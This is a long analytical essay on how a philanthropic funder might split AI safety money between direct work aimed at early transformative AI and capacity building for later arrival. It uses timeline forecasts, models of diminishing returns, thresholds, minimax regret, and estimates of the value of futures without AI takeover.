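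In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) sees essentially no chance of AGI within seven years and notes that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling language models will lead to it. The survey result supports the new-paradigm branch but gives no date for a new paradigm. A more specific objection concerns continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. One reader of Astral Codex Ten summarised the researcher Steven Byrnes as saying that nobody can turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner, and that no one can predict how long it will take to solve this. Another reader thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because a company that trains a new model every couple of months has little reason to build one that learns for years.

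Patel's case against AGI in the next few years rests mainly on continual learning. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to add it to existing models, but he still thought 2032 was an even bet, because OpenAI had released its first GPT model only seven years earlier. Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected "actual AGI" in the next decade or two. He is one of the best-known sceptics about current methods, yet his late branch begins well before what most people mean by "decades later".

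The lack of a known route is weak evidence that the wait will be long. According to Todd, training models to reason did not seem to work before 2023, then progressed rapidly in 2024. That was a smaller step than a new paradigm, but it shows that a method can start working soon after it seemed not to. A funder who relies on the late branch being long needs a view about what is missing and why it is hard to find.

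### What changes when AI does the research

The estimates so far mostly assume that people do the research at something like today's pace. If AI speeds it up, the late branch moves closer. Suppose a new paradigm needs 20 years of work at the present pace, counting from the start of 2027, and so would arrive in 2047. If AI doubles the pace from 2031, the remaining 16 years of work take eight, and the paradigm arrives in 2039. If AI triples the pace instead, it arrives in 2036.

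Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the relevant research but thinks it is unlikely to more than double the pace. He argues that most researchers never have a deep enough idea, that spare time doesn't produce one, and that working three times faster on the wrong thing doesn't help. Demski thinks the larger delay lies between having an idea and building it. A professor's overall vision might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement, and Demski asks what would happen if AI cut that to a few weeks. In his view, the AI would not need to be creative, because people would supply the ideas and try far more of them.

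The companies' reports fit Demski's account better than one in which AI finds the next paradigm by itself. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of an intern. An intern can build and test other people's ideas but rarely supplies the idea behind a new paradigm.

Todd reports that in Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But coding is only part of research. Todd gives the example of an engineer who codes ten times faster but spends half the working week on other things, so total output only about doubles. That is close to Benson-Tilsen's ceiling, and in the example above a doubling was enough to bring the new paradigm forward by eight years.

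None of this requires AI to improve itself in a runaway loop. In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that such a loop probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists his view that self-improvement is uniquely dangerous but "might not even work". Ord's doubt is a good reason to reject forecasts of years of AI progress within months. It is a weaker reason to leave the late branch's dates unchanged, since a single lasting doubling of research speed would bring them forward.

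Faster research could also weaken the limited-inputs argument. Todd describes a race in which AI has to become useful to researchers before companies run out of people to hire, and expects it to be decided between about 2028 and 2032. If slower growth in inputs cut the pace of progress to a third, a threefold speed-up from AI would roughly cancel the slowdown, and the hazard would not fall.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which predicts AI researchers in 2027, implies that they will arrive before research slows. If it is right, a shortage of people is less likely to slow research, because companies could run more AI researchers where they can't hire more human ones. The forecast does less to ease concerns about a limit on chips, since software research cannot quickly produce more lithography machines. It also depends heavily on an estimate of the speed-up at a single company.

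If AI does speed up research, the two branches are not independent, because the length of the late branch depends on how far scaling gets before it stalls. If it stalls while AI is still a minor help to researchers, the search for a new paradigm goes at human speed and may take decades. But the search would start with millions of capable AI assistants if scaling stalled just short of transformative AI. The mixture formula doesn't account for this dependence, since it keeps each branch's timeline fixed and changes only the weight between them.

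The same observation can therefore change both the weight and the dates. In the earlier example, a forecaster who saw AI doing most AI research at the end of 2031 raised the weight on scaling from 18% to 40%. That forecaster should also move the dates for the other 60% earlier. Someone who changed only the weight would overestimate the time left for slow projects.

If general intelligence is still several decades away, the most plausible explanation now is that it depends on an idea outside the companies' current research, so AI could greatly speed up that research without producing it. Benson-Tilsen held roughly this view in 2025 and knew of no leading company working on the ideas that general intelligence needs, but could not say clearly what those ideas are. That is a reason for a funder to hesitate before relying on this view to plan for 2050.

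## When the best allocation splits and when it goes to one side

Even if the funder settles on a 40% chance of early arrival, the best allocation depends heavily on how quickly extra work stops being useful. A small model with illustrative numbers makes this easy to check.

The funder has a budget of 1 and puts a share x into direct work, which helps only if transformative AI comes soon. That has probability p. The remaining 1 − x goes into capacity building, which grows by a factor G and helps only if AI comes late. If D units of work achieve u(D) in whichever branch is true, the funder wants the x that maximises

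V(x) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(G(1 − x))

The examples use p = 0.4 and G = 5 unless they give other values. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply it by 2.6 to 9.3 over a decade. Fivefold growth in a decade requires about 17% a year, near the middle of the 10–25% range.

### How the shape of returns changes the answer

If returns don't diminish, u(D) = D. A unit of direct work is then worth 0.4 and a unit of capacity building is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so capacity building gets the whole budget. The same is true for any p below 5/6 (about 83%). Above that, direct work gets the whole budget, so a mixture is never better than both extremes.

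With logarithmic returns, u(D) = ln D, and every doubling of the work adds the same amount. At the best split, moving a little money either way makes no difference, so the marginal values on the two sides must be equal:

p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x)

The solution is x = p, so the funder puts 40% into direct work. The growth factor does not affect this split. Growth turns each unit of capacity building into five units of work in the late branch, but because there is five times as much work there, each unit adds only a fifth as much.

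The two effects no longer cancel if returns follow a power law, u(D) = D^η, with η between 0 and 1. The closer η is to 1, the more slowly returns diminish. Setting the marginal values equal and rearranging gives

x/(1 − x) = [p/((1 − p)·G^η)]^(1/(1 − η))

At η = 0.3, direct work gets about 22% of the budget. At η = 0.9, it gets roughly nine cents out of $10 million, which is technically an interior solution but in practice gives almost everything to capacity building.

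Returns can also diminish faster than a logarithm. If doubling the work halves the remaining risk, the payoff has the form −1/D. The formula still applies with η = −1, and direct work gets about 65% of the money. In this case, faster growth favours direct work, because a small investment in capacity building grows enough to supply the late branch well. With only 35% of the money, that branch ends up with 2.7 times as much work as the early one.

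The table gives the best share for direct work when early arrival is 40% likely.

| Payoff from D units of work | No growth | Fivefold growth | Tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D^0.9 | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| D^0.5 | 31% | 8% | 4% |
| D^0.3 | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| ln D | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| −1/D | 45% | 65% | 72% |

The last four curves give fairly similar results without growth, but with tenfold growth their results range from 4% to 72%. Two funders who agree about timelines and how fast the field can grow could therefore still make opposite grants, and more forecasting would not settle their disagreement.

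### Which curve is realistic

The usual argument for logarithmic returns starts from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Someone might think a problem is equally likely to cost $1–10 million, $10–100 million or $100 million to $1 billion to solve. Spending $10 million then gives a one in three chance of solving it, and each further third requires ten times the total spending. Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning in the 2015 reply to Ord and concluded that people should consider a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at early and late AI, but warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results.

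A research field contains many problems, some much easier than others. Cotton-Barratt argued in an essay that returns in such fields should also be roughly logarithmic, and gave new drugs as an example. The number of drugs US regulators approve has risen roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. This is only suggestive, because other things may also have slowed drug development.

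The rule is weakest at the start of a field, when returns may diminish more slowly. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. The square root is D^0.5 in the table, so with fivefold growth the best share for direct work is 8% if AI safety behaves like a new field and 40% if it behaves like a mature one. This difference depends heavily on counts of first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress.

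Returns may also diminish at different rates in the two branches. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, a post on the EA Forum, describes logarithmic returns as "fairly conservative" for altruistic projects, partly because someone with years to plan can find a good use for a second million. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety if AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027, and thinks large sums would be easier to use on longer timelines. Both suggest that returns diminish more slowly in the late branch. If returns are logarithmic in the early branch and square-root in the late one, scaled so that extra work is equally valuable in both once the total reaches 1, the best allocation gives 26% to direct work.

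The appendix to Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report supports an adjustment in the other direction. The better people understand how hard a problem is, the more each doubling of effort raises the chance of solving it. If the difficulty of making AI safe could span three orders of magnitude in the early branch and six in the late branch, a doubling raises the chance of success by twice as much in the early branch. The best share for the early branch under logarithmic returns then rises from 40% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

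Of these curves, the logarithm is the most defensible starting point for a whole field, because it follows from not knowing how hard the problems are. But it doesn't justify much confidence in exactly 40%, since modest changes to the assumptions have produced answers from 8% to 57%.

### Money from other people

Logarithmic returns have always led to a split so far because the funder has been the only contributor. A logarithm falls without limit as D approaches zero, so leaving either branch with nothing is infinitely bad. Once others fund some of the work, the funder's first unit has a finite value, and the best allocation may give one side the whole budget.

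Let A be the work that others will have done for the early branch by the time it matters, and B the work they will have done for the late branch. The funder now maximises

V(x) = p·ln(A + x) + (1 − p)·ln(B + G(1 − x))

and the best share is

x = p·(1 + A + B/G) − A

If this comes out below 0, direct work gets nothing, and if it comes out above 1, direct work gets everything.

In the formula, B divided by G is the amount the funder would have to spend on capacity today to match other people's late work. Adding A and the funder's own budget to that amount gives a common pool. A fraction p of the pool should go to direct work, and the funder covers whatever part of that share others have not.

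| Others' early work (A) | Others' late work (B) | Pool | 40% of the pool | Funder's share for direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 11 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The funder gives early arrival a 40% chance in every row, yet the share of the budget for direct work ranges from 0% to 100%. In the last row, others have already done more direct work than is best for the pool as a whole, so the funder puts everything into capacity.

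Growth matters again if other people's late total is fixed. If capacity grew tenfold instead of fivefold, their late total of 20 would be worth only 2 units today. With A = 2, the pool would shrink to 5, the others would already have supplied 40% of it, and the funder's share for direct work would drop from 0.8 to zero. But if the others are building the same kind of capacity, faster growth doubles their late total too, and the share stays at 0.8. The funder therefore needs to know where the later effort will come from. If governments start spending after an alarming incident, their contribution may have little to do with how fast today's movement grows.

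The smaller the funder is compared with everyone else, the less often it should split. With A = 2, a funder with a budget of 1 should split if B is anywhere between 10 and 22.5. A funder with a hundredth of that budget should split only if B is between about 14.95 and 15.08. Nobody can estimate future effort that precisely, so the small funder should give everything to one side. *The one charity theorem* gives the general reason, which is that a small gift barely changes the value of the next dollar anywhere. Returns are therefore almost constant over the whole gift, and when returns are constant, the best allocation gives everything to the side where they are higher.

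For such a donor, the choice depends on whether p/A or (1 − p)·G/B is larger. With A = 2 and B = 20, these are 0.20 and 0.15, so the whole gift goes to direct work. If the late total B were 14 instead of 20, the whole gift would go to capacity building.

### Thresholds

Every curve so far has been steepest at the start or, in the linear case, equally steep throughout. But some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. In *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) studied how to allocate resources when returns follow an S-shaped curve, which starts almost flat, then climbs steeply and levels off. One of their examples is vaccination. The first few doses protect almost only the people who receive them, but once a large part of the population is immune, the disease can't spread easily. They also cite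 data on 4,274 lines of business within firms, in which the chance of producing any patents followed an S-shaped curve as research spending rose.

In the funder's model, a threshold might look like this, with s(D) as the chance of success:

s(D) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(D − 0.7)))

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the two branches as equally likely and leaves out growth. Half a unit of work gives a 12% chance of success, 0.7 units give 50%, and a full unit gives 95%.

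With a budget of 1, concentrating on one branch gives a 95% chance of success if that branch is true and almost none if it isn't, for an overall chance of 48%. Splitting puts half a unit in each branch, which gives a 12% chance whichever is true. With a budget of 2, splitting puts a full unit in each branch and gives a 95% chance overall, compared with 50% for concentrating. The best allocation therefore changes with the budget, even though the funder's beliefs about timelines stay the same.

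The best allocation switches abruptly from one project to an even split at a budget of 1.4, twice the amount at which the curve is steepest. Bobtcheff and colleagues proved that the switch comes at twice that amount for any two identical projects with a symmetrical curve. A funder whose budget grew from 1.3 to 1.5 should cut its original project from 1.3 to 0.75 and start the other one at the same size. If the curve isn't symmetrical, there can be an intermediate range in which both projects get money but one gets more. In that range, the larger project should get less as the total budget rises.

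Growth can let a much smaller budget cover both branches. With the chance of early arrival back at 40% and fivefold growth, a fifth of a budget of 1 becomes a full unit of late work. The funder's best allocation puts about 79% into direct work and gives an 87% chance of success. Putting everything into capacity building would give only a 60% chance, even though the late branch is more likely. Capacity building beyond roughly the first fifth of the budget adds little to the chance of success.

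The same curve connects two arguments in Delaney's blog post *What timelines to act on*. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect the survivable cases to be mostly those where AI comes late, and work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and focus there. In the model, the pessimist puts the early branch on the flat bottom of the curve and the late branch on the steep part, while the optimist puts the early branch on the steep part and the late branch on the flat top. A little extra work adds about 38 times as much at 0.7 units as at 0.2 or 1.2, which could easily outweigh a disagreement about whether p is 30% or 60%.

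These results hold only if the funder knows roughly where the threshold is. If the amount needed could be anything from 0.07 to 7 units, with every doubling in that range equally likely, the median is still 0.7, but splitting becomes the better choice. With a budget of 1 and equally likely branches, splitting gives a 43% chance of success and concentrating gives 29%. Any single threshold is sharp, but averaging over the possible thresholds produces the logarithmic curve again for amounts above 0.07.

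Thresholds therefore matter more for particular projects than for AI safety as a whole. A funder can estimate what a training programme costs and should avoid spending too little to run one. Nobody knows how much alignment research is enough, and existing work may already have taken the field past any early stage in which extra research achieves little.

### Hedging and diminishing returns

The funder in these examples split only when that maximised expected achievement, not to reduce risk. Splitting achieved more when the first units on one side did more good than the last units on the other. Uncertainty about which branch is true, which people often give as a reason to split, doesn't by itself justify splitting if the goal is to maximise expected success.

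An example with constant returns shows why. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and each million spent on the branch that turns out to be true reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Early arrival is 40% likely, and neither investment grows in value over time. Putting everything into training, which helps only if AI arrives late, gives a 60% chance of reducing risk by 1 percentage point, or 0.6 points in expectation. An even split guarantees a reduction of 0.5 points. Splitting removes the possibility of achieving nothing but lowers the expected reduction by 0.1 points.

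The merits of that trade depend on whether altruists should be averse to risk. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that they shouldn't. People may reasonably be cautious about their own prospects, but Snowden thinks they should maximise expected welfare when a choice affects others. In simple cases that means giving to one charity. Snowden accepts that there can be good reasons to give to several in more realistic cases, but thinks the most persuasive reasons apply to large grant-makers.

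Snowden was responding partly to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who holds that a rational person may give good outcomes less weight than their probability. Someone who squares the probability of doing better than the worst case would value the 60% chance of a full point at only 0.36 points, and would prefer the guaranteed half point. This view supports hedging, but it needs its own defence, because uncertainty about AI timelines isn't a reason to accept it.

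A donor who wants to hedge also has to consider how others spend their money. If most of the field's money already goes to direct work, a cautious donor who splits a gift evenly between direct work and training leaves the field almost as unprepared for AI that arrives late as it was before. Giving all of it to training would do more to balance the field's spending. An even split mainly suits a donor who wants to be sure that their own money achieved something, which is a different aim from making the future safer.

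A funder that is unsure why it wants to split its money can ask whether it would still do so if the tenth million on each side achieved as much as the first. If it would, it is hedging and should be willing to accept a lower expected benefit. Otherwise, it is relying on diminishing returns and should try to find out how quickly they set in.

### Minimising the largest regret

The most developed argument for splitting even without diminishing returns doesn't use probabilities. The economist Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease that will infect everyone in a community and kill anyone left untreated. There are two treatments. Only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community will either live or die. If it gives each treatment to half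 the community, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks a reasonable agency could choose either policy.

He recommends minimax regret for policy choices under such ignorance. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The decision-maker works out the largest regret each option could lead to and picks the option with the smallest one.

For the funder, let the whole budget achieve a if it goes to direct work and AI comes early, and b if it goes to capacity building and AI comes late. Returns are constant. With a share x in direct work, the regret is a(1 − x) if AI comes early and b·x if it comes late. Raising x shrinks the early regret and enlarges the late one, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

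x = a/(a + b)

This is always a split if a and b are positive. With a = 1 and b = 5, which represents fivefold growth, direct work gets a sixth of the budget. Manski derived a formula of the same form for choosing between an established policy and a new one. In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school under the existing curriculum, but a new programme could produce anything from 0 to 4. The rule assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the new programme.

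The school district learns how well the new programme works from the pupils who try it, and in Manski's example it raises their share step by step over four years until everyone is in it. The funder lacks this advantage, because direct work may show which safety techniques succeed but reveals little about when transformative AI will arrive. Splitting the budget also guarantees less than splitting treatments in the disease example, where half the people are sure to survive. It guarantees only part of the possible reduction in risk, and the catastrophe still happens to everyone or to no one.

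The main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when the funder has them. The rule puts a sixth of the budget into direct work whether the chance of early arrival is 1% or 95%. At 40%, this split yields 14% less expected benefit than putting everything into capacity building. At 95%, it yields over 60% less than putting everything into direct work, which is the best allocation at that probability.

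A funder that wants to be safe in either branch still has to choose between cautious rules. Minimax regret and maximin both hedge and ignore probabilities, but they recommend opposite splits here. Minimax regret gives direct work one sixth of the budget. Maximin picks the option with the best worst-case result, which with the same payoffs occurs when x = 5(1 − x), so direct work gets five sixths. Maximin favours direct work because direct work achieves less per dollar and so needs more money to reach the same result. Minimax regret favours capacity building because there is more to lose by neglecting it.

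Manski values minimax regret because it needs only the possible payoffs, and policymakers often lack credible probabilities. He was still using it in 2025, in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. AI forecasting gives some support to his worry about probabilities. Kokotajlo's median moved by decades within a few years, so a rule that relied on it would have produced very different allocations before and after the change.

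But a funder who doubts a precise 40% may still be confident that the chance of early arrival is between 20% and 65%. With fivefold growth and constant returns, capacity building has the higher expected benefit at every probability in that range, because direct work does so only above 83%. A funder who minimises the largest regret across the range therefore puts everything into capacity building rather than splitting.

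The rule splits the budget again if the range includes the point at which the two sides are equally good. With equal payoffs, that point is 50%. If the chance of early arrival could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, the largest expected loss from neglecting training is twice the largest expected loss from neglecting direct work, because 30% is twice as far from 50% as 60% is. The rule then gives a third of the budget to direct work and two thirds to training. If new evidence narrowed the range to 30–45%, training would get the whole budget again.

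## How much extra effort is worth in each branch

The calculations so far have mostly treated a unit of work as equally useful in both branches, which is unlikely to be true. Three rough published estimates of the difference disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### How total effort changes the value of one more unit

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report compared two safety problems. The soon problem is to be ready for roughly human-level AI if it arrives within 20 years, by 2035. The later problem is to be ready for it if it arrives in the five decades after that.

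Because nobody knows how hard either problem is, the comparison uses logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier essay, gives the formula, with x as the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y as the most. Once total effort reaches r, the chance of success is

ln(r/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit of effort adds

1 / (r·ln(y/x))

If the plausible range is equally wide for both problems, the logarithm cancels when we compare them, and only 1/r remains. A unit added to a problem that will receive 100 units is therefore worth ten times as much as a unit added to one that will receive 1,000.

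Now let p be the probability of facing each problem, and n the relevance of present work to it, since people who work years ahead may study the wrong kind of system. An extra unit of direct work is then worth an amount proportional to p·n/r, and the comparison is

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the report, estimated these ratios. In their median estimates, the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much total effort. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work was worth about three times as much on the soon problem as on the later one, even though the soon problem had less than a fifth of the combined probability.

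This advantage applies to the next unit of effort and shrinks as people put more effort into the soon problem. If that effort grew to 3.3 times the expected total and nothing else changed, the next unit would be worth the same on either problem.

### What growth does to the comparison

The direct-work formula assumes that effort today has no influence on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this unrealistic and built a growth model that errs the other way. In it, the work done on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, and anyone who raises the total so far by 1% leaves it 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The only thing that matters besides probability is how large one unit is compared with h, the work people have already done:

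v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much past work, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Based on growth alone, later-focused work was about 1.5 times as valuable.

Counting growth instead of direct effects multiplies the value of later-focused work relative to soon-focused work by five. If AI comes later, direct research adds little to the large amount that others will do, but a recruit or a new organisation has decades to attract more work. If AI comes soon, there is little time for growth, and the total amount of research stays small enough for direct research to make a noticeable difference. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people who work on the later problem should mainly aim to attract more work to it, but could not tell whether this was better than direct work on the soon problem.

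A funder choosing between alignment research and training can compare them by combining the two formulas. Suppose people have already done 100 units of later-focused work, so one more unit permanently raises the total by 1%. Suppose also that the soon problem will receive 300 units by its deadline, so one more raises its total by a third of 1%, and that all of this work is relevant. With a 40% chance of early arrival, the growth option scores 0.6 × 1 and the direct option scores 0.4 × 1/3, so growth scores 4.5 times as high. If only a fifth of the boost lasted until it was needed, the two would be about equal. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much of today's growth lasts for decades, and the report has no estimate of that.

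### How firm these ratios are

The researchers discussed the probability ratio before estimating it but gave the other figures without discussion, and their answers varied widely.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
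| Past effort, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

For direct work, combining the estimates least favourable to the soon problem gives 0.12, and combining the most favourable gives 153. For growth, the extremes are 0.17 and 17. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one researcher's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion, and only weakly recommended putting more work into preparing for early arrival.

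The probability ratio is clearly out of date. Ord's median of 2038 implies that arrival before 2035 and arrival in the following 50 years are roughly equally likely. With an even ratio and the other medians unchanged, work on the soon problem is worth 15 times as much as work on the later one in the direct model, and three times as much in the growth model. In the growth model, work on the later problem is worth more only if the soon problem has less than 25% of the combined probability. In the direct model, that threshold is about 6%.

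But the other medians have probably changed too. The estimate that later-focused work was three times as large came before a decade of research on language models. If soon-focused work is now three times as large instead, even odds give 1/3 in the growth model, and later-focused growth is again the better choice. Someone who updates only the probabilities in the 2015 formulas will overstate the case for work aimed at early arrival.

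The direct result also depends on how fast returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve in 2021 for GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health. On that curve, spending ten times as much makes the next dollar 2.4 times less valuable, rather than ten times less valuable. Using 2.4 in Cotton-Barratt's formula changes the soon problem's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to 0.8, which puts the later problem slightly ahead. At even odds, the soon problem would still lead by a factor of 3.6. A curve for GiveWell's grants is poor evidence about alignment research, and Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but the example shows how much the threefold advantage depends on the assumed rate of diminishing returns.

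Uncertainty about future effort raises the expected value of extra work on the later problem. Suppose the soon problem will get 1 unit of effort and the later one will get either 2 or 50, with equal chances. The value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort on the problem. For the later problem, the average of 1/2 and 1/50 is 0.26, the same as if the total were certain to be about 4, even though the average total is 26. Most of the value of later-focused work comes from the possibility that governments and companies won't put in the effort expected of them.

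Scarcity also stops being an advantage when a problem has a threshold. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* points out that the logarithmic curve fails for a task with a known minimum amount of work. Someone who thinks safe AI requires ten years of sequential research should not expect much from extra effort on AI that arrives in three years.

### Neglectedness and tractability

The ratio of total effort measures neglectedness, or how little work other people will do. The ratio of relevance is one part of tractability, or how much a given amount of work can change. Most arguments that early arrival offers higher leverage rely on these two ratios.

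*Timelines to what?* (2026), written by Trevor Levin for Coefficient Giving and drawing on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives reasons why extra effort may be worth more if powerful AI arrives soon. Over a longer period, many more people will turn to the problem, including world leaders, and work already under way will have time to pay off. A short timeline also makes the problem more tractable because it is easier to foresee the circumstances. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon can probably name the countries and companies that will build it, the techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in charge. Levin adds that people may work better on a danger that is close and concrete.

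Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives another reason. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project, and even less if the leading developers were Chinese. Both scenarios become more likely with time.

The late branch has its own advantages. Forethought expects AI to improve more gradually if it arrives later, because slow or expensive progress would delay its arrival and also slow the improvements that follow. Governments would then get more warning, and researchers could have a long time to use human-level AI that they can still control. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* adds that mass unemployment could make slowing AI a popular cause, so measures with no chance today might pass later.

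Other people's beliefs about early arrival also affect how neglected it is. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of embarrassment would keep people from working on it. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for early AI will usually look foolish afterwards, even if the original estimate of a small chance was correct. By 2026 Ord thought that governments, universities and civil society were still doing too little about early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against it and might even be betting on it. If he is right, an extra official who prepares for early arrival is worth more than an extra specialist who does, and the two groups need separate neglectedness ratios.

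Money and people also differ, because funding could grow faster than the field's ability to use it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that donors could give away about $40 billion a year, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much of that might reach AI safety. In its central scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that at first and cannot use it all until 2033. This is one person's scenario, and it depends on guesses about share prices and donors' preferences.

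If the scenario is even roughly right, money donated in 2030 will wait behind other unspent funds, while a person who can run a research group will let the field spend money it already has. The case for capacity building would then depend on training people and founding organisations, and the case for investing money to give later would be weak. A funder with $10 million today would also have a good reason to spend it before 2028.

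### What a good outcome is worth

Cotton-Barratt's formulas treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's note in January 2026, doubted this. They compared cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separated two ways of doing good:

Takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

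Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding one

Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point therefore does twice as much good if the future that follows is twice as valuable.

To estimate that value, they assumed that nearly all of it lies in futures close to the best possible. Reaching one requires meeting four conditions. First, control of almost all the world's resources must not end up with fewer than 20 people. Second, no other disaster, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, can end or badly damage civilisation. Third, enough of the people with power must hold values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. Fourth, society must avoid fixing its values too early, and people who disagree must strike bargains. Each estimate assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and met the earlier conditions, so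 the overall chance is the product of all four.

| Chance of clearing the hurdle | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
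| Reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

Taylor is four or five times as optimistic as MacAskill about 2027 and 2035, but only the ratios between dates affect the timing of work. By their published figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case for Taylor, and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. (Taylor's published total for 2045 is 14%, although the four figures multiply to 16%.)

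The middle date, 2035, does best because later dates lower the risk of an American coup but raise the chance of a decisive Chinese lead. Taylor put the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over everyone else at 85% in the 2027 case and 55% in the 2035 case, and the chance that a small group then seizes power there at 22% and 10%. The chance of a decisive Chinese lead rises from 10% to 30%, with a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it happens. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, in 2027, and 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50, or about 21%, in 2035. By 2045, the growing chance of a Chinese lead outweighs the falling risk of an American coup.

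This first hurdle makes only a small difference, adding 5% to the value of the 2035 case for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. Most of the advantage comes from values and from reflection and bargaining, which each add between 10% and 22%. Taylor described those figures as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the one for reflection and bargaining. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but China's growing influence changed their minds. They warned that the shortest timeline could come out best if they used a slightly different model or repeated the exercise on another day. They wanted readers to see the need to count the value of the future at all.

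The year 2035 falls in the gap between the two branches, so that case matters most to a forecaster who thinks AI is likely to arrive in the middle years. For a choice between an early branch and one decades away, 2027 and 2045 are the better comparison. The later future is then worth 0.75 times as much as the earlier one by Taylor's estimate and 0.96 times as much by MacAskill's. For work against takeover, this slightly favors the early branch, which is nearly the reverse of the headline result.

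### Different advice for researchers, funders and reformers

MacAskill and Taylor gave different advice to different people because the other half of takeover impact, the reduction in risk, depends on what each person can offer. Prioritizing the 2027 case makes sense only for someone who could reduce risk by 30–50% more in 2027 than in 2035. They thought experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, since skilled people would be scarcer than money on short timelines.

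They advised funders to aim closer to 2035, partly because large sums are easier to use on longer timelines. A later arrival also makes it more likely that funders will have a period when they can hire AI workers. That would remove the usual limit on spending, because once one AI can do a job, a funder can buy any number of equally good copies.

People who want to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover, for example by preventing coups or improving public debate, should tentatively focus on around 2045. Their work matters only if humanity keeps control, and MacAskill and Taylor thought that was more likely on longer timelines because more safety research would be done and progress would be slower at the critical time. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in the early case and 80% in the late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. They did not know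 whether people could achieve a larger or smaller improvement by then.

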